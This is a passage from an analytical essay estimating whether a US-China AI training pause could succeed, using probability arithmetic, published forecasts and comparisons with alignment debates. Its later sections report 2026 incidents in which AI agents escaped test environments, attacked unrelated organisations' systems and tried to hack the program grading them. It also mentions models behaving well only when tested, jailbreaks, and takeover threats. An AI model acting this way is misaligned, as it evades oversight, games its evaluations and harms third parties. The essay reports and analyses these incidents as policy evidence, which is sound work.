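A pause cannot both collapse early and last forever, so a critic who gives early collapse a 60 percent chance can give at most 40 percent to a pause that never ends. Some of that 40 percent must also go to a pause that ends well. Belrose made clear that her objections applied to different scenarios. She thought a global pause was unlikely, and that it would do more harm than good if it happened.

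Some versions of the two fears are compatible. According to antra, governments could restrict training for three or four years at most before somebody cheated, and politics would make the restrictions almost impossible to lift. Both could happen if the law stayed in force but only honest developers obeyed it. A global police state would not fit this scenario, because a government that watched everyone would presumably catch the cheaters.

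The design of a pause affects whether it is more likely to end too early or outlast its purpose. A ban by one country with no inspectors will probably end too early, because its companies can keep pointing to foreign competitors. A treaty with its own enforcement agency and no end date is more likely to outlast its purpose. A sunset clause reduces that risk but makes an early end more likely, because each renewal gives a reluctant government an easy chance to leave.

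### Whether weak rules lead to stronger ones

Governments are much more likely to adopt weak rules than a pause, so it matters whether weak rules help or hinder a pause later. Safety tests and incident reports would do little by themselves to stop an AI system from escaping control, but they could give officials experience, show them who has large data centres and alert the public to frightening behaviour. Protection for whistleblowers could do the same with little burden. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if necessary. They think many such measures would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

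The opposite view is that weak rules use up political will. Legislators who have passed one AI law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners who spent years on that law have less time to push for a stronger one. Manheim doubted that treaties often backfire, but thought there was a better case that a treaty can prevent a stronger one. The 1963 test ban may be an example. It removed much of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and governments did not agree to ban all nuclear tests until 1996, in a treaty that has still not taken effect. The Montreal Protocol, however, began with modest cuts that its members later deepened.

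Psychology research does not settle whether weak laws lead to stronger ones either. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues combined studies testing salespeople's long-held belief that someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some pointed the other way. Even if strong laws often follow weak ones, growing public concern may have caused both.

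A group that campaigns for a pause loses almost nothing by endorsing a weak bill if no stronger bill is competing with it. The group loses more if it spends most of its staff's time on the weak bill, or if legislators treat that bill as a substitute for the Sanders-Casar ban.

A law that created a register of large data centres and trained inspectors would save months of preparation for a later pause. One that only required companies to publish safety plans would add little, because most leading companies already publish them, yet legislators could still cite it as proof that they had acted.

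## Combining the evidence into a probability

Whether the two-year pause from the opening example works depends mainly on five conditions: the US government wants a pause, the Chinese government wants one, each can check on the other, both comply until the end, and researchers make good use of the time. The simplest way to estimate the pause's chances is to give each condition a probability and multiply. The probabilities in the next few paragraphs illustrate this method and are not estimates for a real pause.

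If each of the five conditions for a pause has a 0.7 chance, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7^5, or about 0.17, so a pause would be unlikely even though each condition is likely.

The result changes if the conditions are linked. Suppose that once the US government wants a pause, the other four conditions each have a 0.9 chance, because the US would pay for inspections and China would see that the US had changed its mind. The chance of success is then 0.7 × 0.9^4, or about 0.46.

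Governments may also try again after a failure. If they make three independent attempts, each with the original 0.168 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.832^3, or 0.42.

### How the arithmetic can mislead

Multiplying is correct as long as each number is the chance of meeting a condition given that the earlier ones already hold. Many very low estimates mistakenly judge each condition separately and multiply the results as if the conditions were independent. Reaching 0.46 doesn't require more optimism about any single condition. If Chinese agreement has a 0.9 chance when Washington wants a pause and a 0.23 chance when it doesn't, its overall chance is still 0.7. The 0.23 doesn't lower the estimate further, because a pause that Washington rejects has already failed.

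Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, said in an August 2026 Lawfare podcast that China would be more likely to make a deal if the United States had already put serious rules in place at home. He regretted that in *AI 2040* almost nothing important happens until the two countries agree. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also thinks slower American progress would slow China, whose companies build heavily on American work.

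Links between the conditions can also lower the combined probability. If American eagerness for a pause convinced Chinese officials that they could safely cheat, the chance of lasting compliance might fall from 70 to 40 percent, and the chance of meeting all five conditions would fall from 17 to about 10 percent.

Another error is to list only obstacles. A critic can nearly always think of one more, and each lowers the product. Splitting every condition in two and giving all ten parts a 0.7 chance reduces the total from 17 percent to under 3 percent, although nothing about the pause has changed. If a condition with a 0.7 chance has two equally likely, independent parts, each part must have a chance of about 0.84. Lists of obstacles also tend to leave out substitutes. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that tamper-resistant monitoring devices will be ready, and a 0.5 chance that resident inspectors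 could do the job if they aren't. The chance of workable checks is then 0.85.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi defends the AI Futures Project's scenario by pointing out that a future without any unlikely events would be even less likely. The same reasoning applies to a continued race. To keep racing for another ten years, AI companies need to avoid an accident that frightens governments into stopping them, a war over Taiwan, and a shortage of money or electricity. A long enough list of such conditions would make that future look improbable too. A sceptic can fairly reply that a race can continue in many different ways, while only a few kinds of agreement would count as a working pause.

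Supporters make the opposite error when they leave out obstacles. *AI 2040* depicts a plan that works, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that in it America "makes only good choices" while other countries behave naturally. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. A recommendation can reasonably leave obstacles out, but vivid detail can make a story more convincing while making that exact story less likely.

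Writing a plan out in detail is still a good way to find missing conditions. Kokotajlo compares it to military war games. He told Lawfare that in a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the officer playing the American side ambushed the attacking fleet and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know the Japanese were coming. The five conditions above also leave something out, which is ending the pause safely. Adding that condition with a probability of 0.7 would lower the estimate from 17 to 12 percent.

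The calculation with three attempts assumes there is time for all of them. Negotiations on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 and took five years to produce a treaty. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which would probably leave time for one serious attempt at a pause. If there is an even chance of having time for one attempt or three, the 42 percent falls to 30 percent.

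Attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, such as a president who opposes any slowdown. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 27 percent. A failed attempt that backfires, for instance by revealing that one side cheated, could rule out another.

### Where the analyst and the negotiator disagree

The retired negotiator and the semiconductor analyst from the opening example can use the same five conditions to find where they disagree. The table gives illustrative probabilities for a two-year pause agreed before the end of 2028. Each is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

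| Condition | Analyst | Negotiator | Evidence they weigh differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US government wants a pause | 0.1 | 0.4 | President Trump's opposition; growing alarm in Congress and the companies |
| The Chinese government accepts the terms | 0.5 | 0.8 | China's interest in stopping while behind; its need for chips |
| Each can check the other | 0.6 | 0.9 | The size of frontier data centres; smuggled chips |
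| Both comply for two years | 0.6 | 0.85 | The 1958 test moratorium; the Soviet germ weapons programme |
| Researchers use the time well | 0.5 | 0.8 | Whether current models can teach them enough |
| All five | 0.009 | 0.20 | |

The analyst gives the pause about a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and the negotiator gives it about 20 percent. Most of the difference comes from the first two rows. The negotiator's probability that the two governments will agree is about six times the analyst's, and her probability that an agreed pause will work is about three times his. She gives an agreed pause a 61 percent chance of working, so she can assume it would succeed by default and still expect the governments not to sign.

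The table also shows that news about American willingness would change the analyst's total more than news about checks. If better monitoring devices convinced him that the negotiator was right about checks, his total would rise only from 0.9 to about 1.4 percent. If he came to share her view of American willingness, it would rise to 3.6 percent.

### Forecasts that people have published

The most relevant published forecasts come from a supplement to Plan A, as reported in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). Five of the plan's six authors gave estimates, which ranged from 3 to 15 percent for Plan A happening. All five thought the most likely future was a race at nearly full speed, which they call Plan D, with estimates from 25 to 50 percent. 80,000 Hours gives a slightly higher range of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the difference.

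Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare on 3 August, said Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent after the July attack on Hugging Face. Kokotajlo did not dispute or explain the figures. Earlier in the interview, he had called the letter from more than a thousand AI company employees very encouraging, because companies that had planned to race now seemed willing to consider something else. The attack and the letter came within weeks of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the changes.

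In this revision, the probability of the race fell by ten percentage points, while the probability of Plan A rose by only three. The other seven must have gone to other futures, which include a short slowdown by American companies, American sabotage of Chinese projects and an indefinite halt. An incident can therefore make an unrestrained race look much less likely without making a treaty look much more likely.

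These forecasts are about adoption. Eli Lifland, another author, separately estimated what would follow. According to Hamamoto, Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if governments attempt it from early 2029, compared with 25 percent for the race. He gives Plan A a 42 percent chance of leading to a great future. Multiplying the authors' range for adoption by Lifland's 72 percent gives roughly a 2 to 11 percent chance that Plan A happens and prevents a takeover.

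The next table sets these forecasts beside two that Matthew Barnett made in 2023.

| Forecaster | Question | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Will the United States adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models? | Late 2023 | 60–90% |
| Barnett | Will society restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay its spread by more than ten years? | September 2023 | 10–50% |
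| Five Plan A authors | Will Plan A actually happen? | July 2026; Hamamoto checked the figures in October | 3–15% |
| Plan A authors | Will Plan A, or something like it, actually happen? | July 2026 | 5–20% |
| Kokotajlo | Will Plan A happen? | By 3 August 2026 | 18% |

None of these questions fits the two-year pause. Plan A requires far more openness about research than a simple pause would, which makes it harder to adopt. But in the scenario the deal comes in 2029, after a presidential election fought largely over AI, so the odds given for it include a future in which someone other than Trump is president. A pause agreed before the end of 2028 would need Trump's consent.

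The forecasters are also a small group who share many assumptions. They expect AI to become extremely powerful within a few years, and someone who doesn't would see less reason for governments to agree. On the other hand, people who campaign for a plan usually have a motive to exaggerate its chances, yet these forecasters think theirs will probably not happen.

An expert panel or prediction market could give a more independent estimate, but only if the question were about an international pause itself, such as "Will the United States and China announce, before 1 January 2029, a halt of at least two years to all training runs above 10^26 operations?" A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not answer that, and neither does a market on American law, such as the one Barnett set up. The question about the announcement would cover only adoption, so a forecaster would need further questions to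 estimate whether the pause would last and whether it would reduce the risk.

### How new evidence should change an estimate

The standard rule for updating an estimate is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. A 10 percent chance of success means odds of 1 to 9. If a piece of news is three times as likely to appear when the effort is going to succeed as when it is going to fail, we multiply the odds by three. The new odds are 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a 25 percent chance of success.

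Counting imaginary cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 efforts, 10 succeed and 90 fail. If the news appears in 6 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures, it appears in 24 cases, 6 of which are successes.

News should change an estimate only to the extent that it is likelier under one outcome than the other. A friendly summit between Trump and Xi should barely change anybody's estimate if leaders are almost as likely to hold one on the way to failure as on the way to success. Kokotajlo's revision from 15 to 18 percent was small by this measure, because it treats July's events as about 1.2 times as likely if Plan A is going to happen as if it isn't.

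It is easy to count the same news several times. A hearing, a newspaper editorial and a senator's speech that all respond to one incident are not three independent signs of political will. Multiplying the odds by three for each would raise a 10 percent probability to 75 percent.

The absence of news is also evidence, at least when a forecast has a deadline. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the two governments will agree to a pause within two years, with every month equally likely. If a year passes without an agreement, the chance for the remaining year is about 5 percent, even if there has been no visible setback.

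### The 2026 intrusions as a test of political will

Many supporters of a pause expect a serious incident to persuade governments to act. This expectation was partly tested in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers.

A fair test should start from what people expected beforehand. In the first half of July, before the public knew of these intrusions, Kokotajlo predicted that the US president would at some point panic about AI. He hoped that ideas like Plan A would already be part of the debate by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, which relayed his remarks from the Washington Post. Semafor's sceptical article from the same days described brave global leadership as scarcer than AI chips. It made no specific prediction about incidents, but anyone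 who agreed with it would have expected speeches and voluntary promises, followed by more racing.

Congress did react. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, in which they wrote that the intrusions had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. Two House members from opposite parties promoted a bill to require a kill switch, and another pair promoted a comprehensive bill called the Frontier Act.

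The intrusions were probably not the only cause. Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced their bill in 2025, and Solender links several of the newer efforts to current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees going public with their fears about the technology. If those warnings influenced Congress more than the intrusions did, there is less reason to expect an incident to create political will.

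In a post on 14 September, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Yet the same day, the Atlantic Council reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for his meeting with Xi. That meeting led to the incident channel and the dialogue but no limit on training. In Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before the November election, and AP reported that by early December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

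This record supports a modest version of the claim. The intrusions gave a concrete argument to legislators who already wanted to regulate AI, and the bills that gained most from it provide for testing, monitoring or switching off AI systems. AP reports that some Republicans have also joined Democrats in proposing to slow development. But neither party's leaders have backed a pause.

The evidence counts slightly against the stronger claim that an incident would create enough political will for a US-China pause. Suppose, for illustration, that this mix of events had a 20 percent chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 10 percent chance in June should then give it about 7 percent in December. Someone who already expected Congress to take at least a year would barely change their estimate.

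Past crises don't establish how quickly to expect a response. Solender lists three large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductor manufacturing and guns, that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The infrastructure law came ten months after the attack and the semiconductor law about a year and a half after, so five months without an AI law is not very long.

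But those two laws mainly spent money, which is easier than restricting an industry. The gun law is a closer comparison. Congress passed it within about five weeks of a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, but it was fairly modest. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to extend background checks failed in the Senate with 54 votes, short of the 60 that most legislation needs. A list of laws that followed crises leaves out cases like this, where the bill failed.

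### Polls, the midterms and local votes

Public opinion looks more favourable than Congress. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", and AP says the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. This makes it safer for a politician to support a slowdown.

The poll can't show whether the intrusions changed anyone's mind, because that would require an earlier poll with the same question. A 2025 poll had already found a majority for delaying superintelligence, but with a different question. Neither poll measured whether people would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or give up some economic growth. Majority support also doesn't show how many people would change their vote over AI.

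The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections probably raises the chance of a federal AI law, but it is much weaker evidence that the intrusions created political will. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm election since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002, so Democratic gains were likely even without the intrusions. Better evidence would be candidates who won close races by campaigning on AI, or Republicans who changed position to keep their seats.

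A Democratic Congress also can't make a treaty with China by itself. Trump would still conduct the negotiations, and if he vetoed a domestic law, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. After the midterms, the analyst might reasonably raise his probability of an American audit law a good deal, but raise his 0.1 for American willingness to pause only slightly.

Local votes against data centres are even weaker evidence. Residents can reject a data centre because they expect higher electricity bills, noise or a strain on the water supply, and they might vote the same way even if AI were safe. The company can then build elsewhere. The votes would be stronger evidence about a pause if opponents had campaigned mainly on the danger of losing control of AI, or if opposition had risen sharply after the intrusions.

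Two predictions about the new Congress are specific enough to check against events. Phil Aroneanu, whose group campaigns for a halt to frontier development, told AP that even people in the "let it rip" camp recognise that their position is hard to defend. He predicted that once it breaks, it will "break dramatically". Nat Purser, who wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential". If Congress passes an audit law by the end of 2027 but doesn't restrict training, that will support Purser's prediction more than Aroneanu's.

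Supporters should say in advance how serious an incident would have to be to test their claim, and how much time governments should get to respond. Otherwise the claim can survive any number of ignored incidents. They can already reply, perhaps correctly, that the 2026 intrusions weren't serious enough, since nobody is known to have died. Sceptics who dismissed the September dialogue as mere talk should likewise say which agreement would count as more than talk.

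### What would change the estimate most

The last table lists events that should change an estimate of whether a US-China pause will work. The strengths are rough judgements. A strength of ×5 means that the event is five times as likely if the effort will succeed as if it will fail, and ÷5 means the reverse. The final column applies each event separately to a starting probability of 10 percent.

A binding limit on training has the largest multiplier because a pause can't work without one. The multiplier is ten, on the assumption that one in ten efforts that eventually fail would also adopt such a limit. Inspections would normally be part of the same agreement, so multiplying by both in full would count some of the same evidence twice.

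Violations can occur only after an agreement is in force, when the estimate should already be much higher than 10 percent. If it were 53 percent, for example, a violation that leads to the agreed penalty would raise it to 69 percent, while an unpunished one would lower it to 18 percent. The increase is modest because the violation also shows that one side was willing to cheat.

A collapse of talks would make an agreement less likely but wouldn't rule one out. The Geneva conference on a nuclear test ban adjourned without agreement in January 1962, but a treaty followed in August 1963. If the AI dialogue ended over tariffs, that would also be weaker evidence against an AI agreement than if it ended over inspections.

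| Future observation | Direction | Rough strength | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments adopt a binding limit on training | Towards success | Very strong, ×10 | 53% |
| Each agrees to admit the other's inspectors to its largest data centres | Towards success | Strong, ×5 | 36% |
| Inspectors catch a violation and the violator pays the agreed penalty | Towards success | Moderate, ×2 | 18% |
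| The leaders issue another joint statement without limits | Slightly towards success | Very weak, ×1.1 | 11% |
| A serious incident brings no binding response within a year | Towards failure | Moderate, ÷2 | 5% |
| Talks on AI collapse and neither side tries to restart them | Towards failure | Fairly strong, ÷3 | 4% |
| Inspectors catch a violation and nobody punishes it | Towards failure | Strong, ÷5 | 2% |

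## How the judgement compares with views on technical alignment

Most people who estimate a pause's chances also have a view on whether developers will solve technical alignment, and many expect one to succeed by default and the other to fail. Some think developers will solve alignment unless something specific goes wrong, but that diplomacy will fail unless everything goes right. Others doubt the developers and hope for a treaty. Critics have called both positions inconsistent, and the criticism is fair if the two problems are alike.

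### Who holds which pair of defaults

Nora Belrose is the clearest example of someone with opposite defaults. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she argued that alignment research was going well and that a global pause was very unlikely. Her optimism about alignment rested largely on what she called the white box argument. Developers can read and change every weight in an AI model, whereas parents can't observe or edit the 100 trillion connections in a child's brain. Parents have to rely on example, praise and punishment, and most children still grow up reasonably kind. Training an AI model adjusts all its weights in the direction that improves its score. Belrose thought this would almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because training favours the simplest solution that scores well and such a plan wouldn't improve the score.

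Scher and colleagues describe the same weights as effectively opaque. A frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them, and nobody can say with certainty why it made a particular choice. Belrose could answer that training needs only a score, not an understanding of each weight. But an honest model and one that merely looks honest to its examiners could get the same score. The dispute is then over whether training tends to produce the honest one, and access to the weights alone doesn't settle that.

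The MIRI researchers expect developers to fail to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. On regulation, they treat adoption and effectiveness as separate questions, which Belrose answers together. They believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist. They therefore assume that governments won't adopt it by default, but that it would succeed almost by default if they did.

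Nate Soares was gloomier about governments in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He put the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes at more than 90 percent, and his list of things that could go wrong included governments flailing around and blocking a group that might have prevented the disaster.

Matthew Barnett comes closest to expecting both to succeed. He thought alignment would probably be fairly easy, partly because GPT-4 already seemed more ethical to him than a large share of humans. He also argued that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves and then use it to help supervise the next. One reader objected that when researchers tested such a chain, it helped with chess puzzles but not with training a chatbot's reward model, which scores its answers.

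Barnett expected American safety rules rather than a global pause, and he worried that restrictions might last too long. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he divides past moratoriums into those governments soon lifted and those they later turned into indefinite bans. He puts the 1958 nuclear test moratorium in the second group because of the 1963 treaty, although testing had resumed in between.

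Almost nobody seems to believe that alignment will fail by default and regulation will succeed. The nearest example is a 2023 post, *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*. Its writer bets that governments are more likely to impose good enough controls on hardware or data than developers are to align a superintelligence in time and have it carry out a "pivotal act". A pivotal act is a drastic step, such as disabling the world's AI chips, that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. The bet is only a comparison, so both probabilities could be low. It also compares regulation with alignment and a pivotal act combined, so alignment alone might still be more likely than regulation.

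| | Regulation succeeds by default | Regulation fails by default |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds by default | Barnett, for domestic rules | Belrose, for a global pause |
| Alignment fails by default | No clear holder | Soares; Scher and colleagues, for adoption only |

Barnett and Belrose could both be right about regulation, since the United States could pass a testing law even if countries never agree to a pause.

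Dario Amodei and Joe Carlsmith don't fit in the table. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but he doesn't think alignment will be solved without deliberate effort. He believes that AI can be built safely, that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that his company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation, which he considers easier than an international agreement. Yet he thinks thorough success remains possible, and he wants serious work on both restraint and alignment.

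### The charge of inconsistency

One of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* criticizes people who distrust AI but trust regulators. An agency has refused Brian's request for compute, and he protests that the agency exists to reduce catastrophic risk. His colleague Barbara tells him that he would never assume an AI pursues a goal just because somebody built it for that purpose. She says the agency has procedures instead of goals because it came out of a coalition whose members wanted incompatible things. When Brian suggests changing it, she replies that governments aren't exactly "corrigible" either, using alignment researchers' word for a system that lets people correct it.

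1a3orn cites American environmental review law, which is meant to protect the environment but has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects and not many similar renewable projects.

*AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, draws the same parallel. It describes a "regulatory alignment problem" in four popular proposals: compulsory disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. A rule may fail to reduce the risk it was written for, or it may conflict with other things society values. Similarly, an AI developer can reward the wrong behaviour, or get the right behaviour with harmful side effects.

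The charge holds against anyone who expects an agency to reduce risk simply because its founding law tells it to, but it is weaker against someone who has looked at how the agency would operate. Regulators are people who mostly understand what the public wants and don't want to die in a catastrophe. A legislature can also restrain them by cutting their budget, while an AI that has copied itself onto other people's computers may be harder to restrain.

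In 2023, Holly Elmore, who was campaigning for a pause, asked why people would reject regulation for being imperfect if they really thought humanity was on track to die. A year earlier, the same people had seemed resigned to dying because nobody would solve alignment.

One reply was that she had treated two groups of pause critics as one. The first group had never believed the gloomy forecasts and saw no need to argue with them until the forecasts began to influence policy. The second group had believed them, and had liked the idea of regulation while it was remote enough to imagine it working perfectly. When it seemed that governments might really act, this group remembered how officials had handled Covid.

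Elmore's charge applies only to the second group, and even they have a partial defence, since a bad law could make a desperate situation worse. But the more certain they are of disaster, the less a law could worsen it. One person who answered Elmore disagreed with the pessimists. He thought the risk from misaligned AI was nearer 5 percent than 95 and feared that heavy regulation could lead to permanent totalitarianism, so his position was consistent.

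A similar charge applies to some optimists about alignment. Belrose wrote that it is nearly impossible to get any complex system exactly right on the first try, so she wanted researchers to keep building models and correcting them. A treaty is also a complex system that can be corrected, as the members of the Montreal Protocol repeatedly did with theirs. Yet she objected that a pause would probably do more harm than good unless governments implemented it perfectly. Her best reply would be that engineers can retrain a model far faster than governments can renegotiate a treaty.

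To explain why people have opposite defaults for the two problems, Soares says that people who work on the technology know it is in a bad state but imagine that the policy experts have their part under control, while the policy experts imagine the same about the engineers. If he is right, some opposite defaults reflect ignorance of the other field rather than a real difference between the problems.

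### Soares's argument and treaties

Soares argued in a 2022 post that most possible futures end in ruin and only a narrow range leads to survival. He wrote it because people kept asking how he could be so sure of such a specific disaster. "Disjunctive" in the post's title means that any one of many failures would be enough to cause ruin.

He groups the requirements for survival into three sets. First, there has to be a way to use AI to prevent a catastrophe, and a careful organisation needs enough time to carry it out. Second, researchers have to notice every lethal alignment problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before they have a truly general AI to study. Third, the organisation that builds such an AI first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, without leaking the technology to less careful people.

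Soares concedes that the requirements are linked, mainly through how competent people and institutions are, so he doesn't multiply their probabilities as if they were independent, which is the error described in the last section. A world that could solve one of these problems could probably solve others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. But he considers humanity's competence very low. He cites the American government's response to Covid, in which he says it banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He doubts that the response to a warning from an AI accident would be any better.

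One reader objected that the argument assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that humans are poor at science compared with what is possible. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in about three days to surpass what people had learned about Go in 2,500 years. He admitted that this isn't proof. Go has fixed rules and a program can easily practise it millions of times, but nobody can rehearse taking over the world that way. Another reader complained that Soares had left out routes to safety, such as a frightening accident followed by a huge effort, or AI taking much longer to arrive.

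The argument also applies to treaties, because a pause needs several things to go right, and many of them depend on the same governments that Soares distrusts. Anyone he convinces about alignment has good reason to be pessimistic about treaties too, unless political competence improves faster than technical competence.

But the consequences of failing are different. In Soares's view, each technical failure can end in ruin. A treaty can fail in many ways and, unless it backfires, leave the world about where it started. His reasoning therefore supports a high probability that a pause fails, but not an equally high probability that attempting one ends in disaster.

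A pause is also a slightly less useful backup for alignment if both depend on how competent governments and companies are about AI. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they become much more competent. If they do, alignment has a 60 percent chance of success and a pause has a 50 percent chance. If they don't, the chances are 10 and 5 percent. Overall, alignment has a 20 percent chance and a pause has a 14 percent chance. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 31 percent. Because both tend to fail in the same futures, it is about 28 percent, which is still higher than the 20 percent for alignment alone.

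### Where the two problems differ

Developers have already had many chances to correct weak models, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will get only one chance with the first AI that could overpower humanity. Soares compares that AI to a space probe, which engineers may not be able to repair after launch. Belrose agrees that a sudden jump in ability would be very dangerous, but she expected gradual progress, with each model only modestly more capable than the last and well-tested models helping to align new ones.

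A failed treaty usually leaves governments free to try again, as the nuclear powers did between 1958 and 1963. This is a sound reason to be less pessimistic about treaties than Soares is about alignment. But both a treaty and a better training method would come too late once somebody has built an AI that people can't control.

The speed of AI progress thus affects both problems in the same direction. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* describes a 2011 debate in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement whose AI learns to improve itself. He expected the resulting explosion in ability to take weeks or hours, not years. Engineers would then have one attempt at alignment, and legislators would have no time to act. If AI improves visibly over many years, both groups get time to learn. Someone who is optimistic about alignment because they expect gradual progress should therefore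 be somewhat more optimistic about how governments will respond, too.

Engineers get faster feedback than policymakers. A researcher can change a model and test it within days, whereas the West took nearly two decades to confirm that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. This difference supports Belrose's pair of defaults more than any other does, but quick feedback helps only if a model's behaviour in tests reveals what it would do with more power.

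Alignment and arms control can both involve an opponent who adapts. A government that wants to cheat can study the inspectors' methods, and a misaligned AI may behave well only when it recognises a test. Developers have an advantage because they can read a model's weights, copy it and run it thousands of times, which inspectors can't do with a foreign government. But inspectors face people of roughly their own ability, while the developers of a superintelligence would have to outwit something much smarter than themselves. In this respect, alignment looks easier than arms control with today's models, but much harder with the superintelligent ones that worry Soares.

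There is also more past experience with treaties than with alignment. States have signed thousands of treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of some of them, but nobody has yet succeeded or failed at aligning a superintelligence. A forecaster can reasonably be fairly confident that a given treaty will disappoint but unsure whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible. That would justify a wider range of estimates for alignment, but not optimism.

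Partial success is worth more with a pause than with alignment, because the extra alignment research stays useful even if the treaty later collapses. Belrose would say that alignment doesn't have to be perfect either. She quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls a human assistant aligned if the assistant is trying hard to do what the employer wants, even if the assistant makes mistakes. But while an assistant with ordinary powers can make many mistakes safely, the same error rate could be disastrous in a system that runs a country's power grid and weapons.

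Alignment may not be enough on its own. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that one developer's safe AI doesn't stop another from building a dangerous one, so governments would still need to restrict access. A commenter replied that a well-aligned AI with a head start could expand industry into space and build defences that no later rival could match. The post's writer doubted that voters would let any AI become that powerful, even if its makers insisted it was on humanity's side.

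If the writer is right, people who expect alignment to succeed and regulation to fail have less reason for comfort than they think, because they need some regulation too. A pause also depends on alignment research, because it can't end safely until someone knows how to judge whether a model is safe. The same commenter says the biggest obstacle to strict regulation is doubt about how dangerous misaligned AI would be. If so, alignment research that demonstrated a high risk might do more for a treaty than lobbying would.

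### What the 2026 evidence says about alignment

In 2023 Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned. Developers now release agents that work for long periods with little supervision, and some have behaved much worse than GPT-4. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face as a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded them.

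No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that a swarm with the same goals and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, but he also said that it had had similar, less severe incidents. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Claude broke out of a supposedly sealed test and entered the systems of three real companies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has since documented more unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

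Other failures are weaker evidence about alignment. According to Digital Trends, militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while developing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all, and the militants did not end up with a working weapon. Belrose distinguishes alignment from robustness, which is resistance to people who try to manipulate a model. The Yemen case is mostly a failure of robustness. Scher and colleagues use jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, as evidence that alignment is in trouble. Belrose would reject that evidence, because even very good people can be fooled. Her distinction doesn't apply to the Hugging Face attack, since no user tricked those agents into it.

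The incidents are strong evidence against the view that developers using current methods will get alignment right without unusual effort. They don't show that alignment is impossible, and they help in one respect, because researchers can study misbehaviour they can see. Amodei says current models offer almost endless insight. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The year's evidence is therefore a reason to raise estimates of both how dangerous AI is without a pause and how much researchers could achieve during one.

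### Why the default does not settle the policy

A simple formula shows when a pause that will probably fail is still worth attempting:

Gain = s(ar − t) − (1 − s)f

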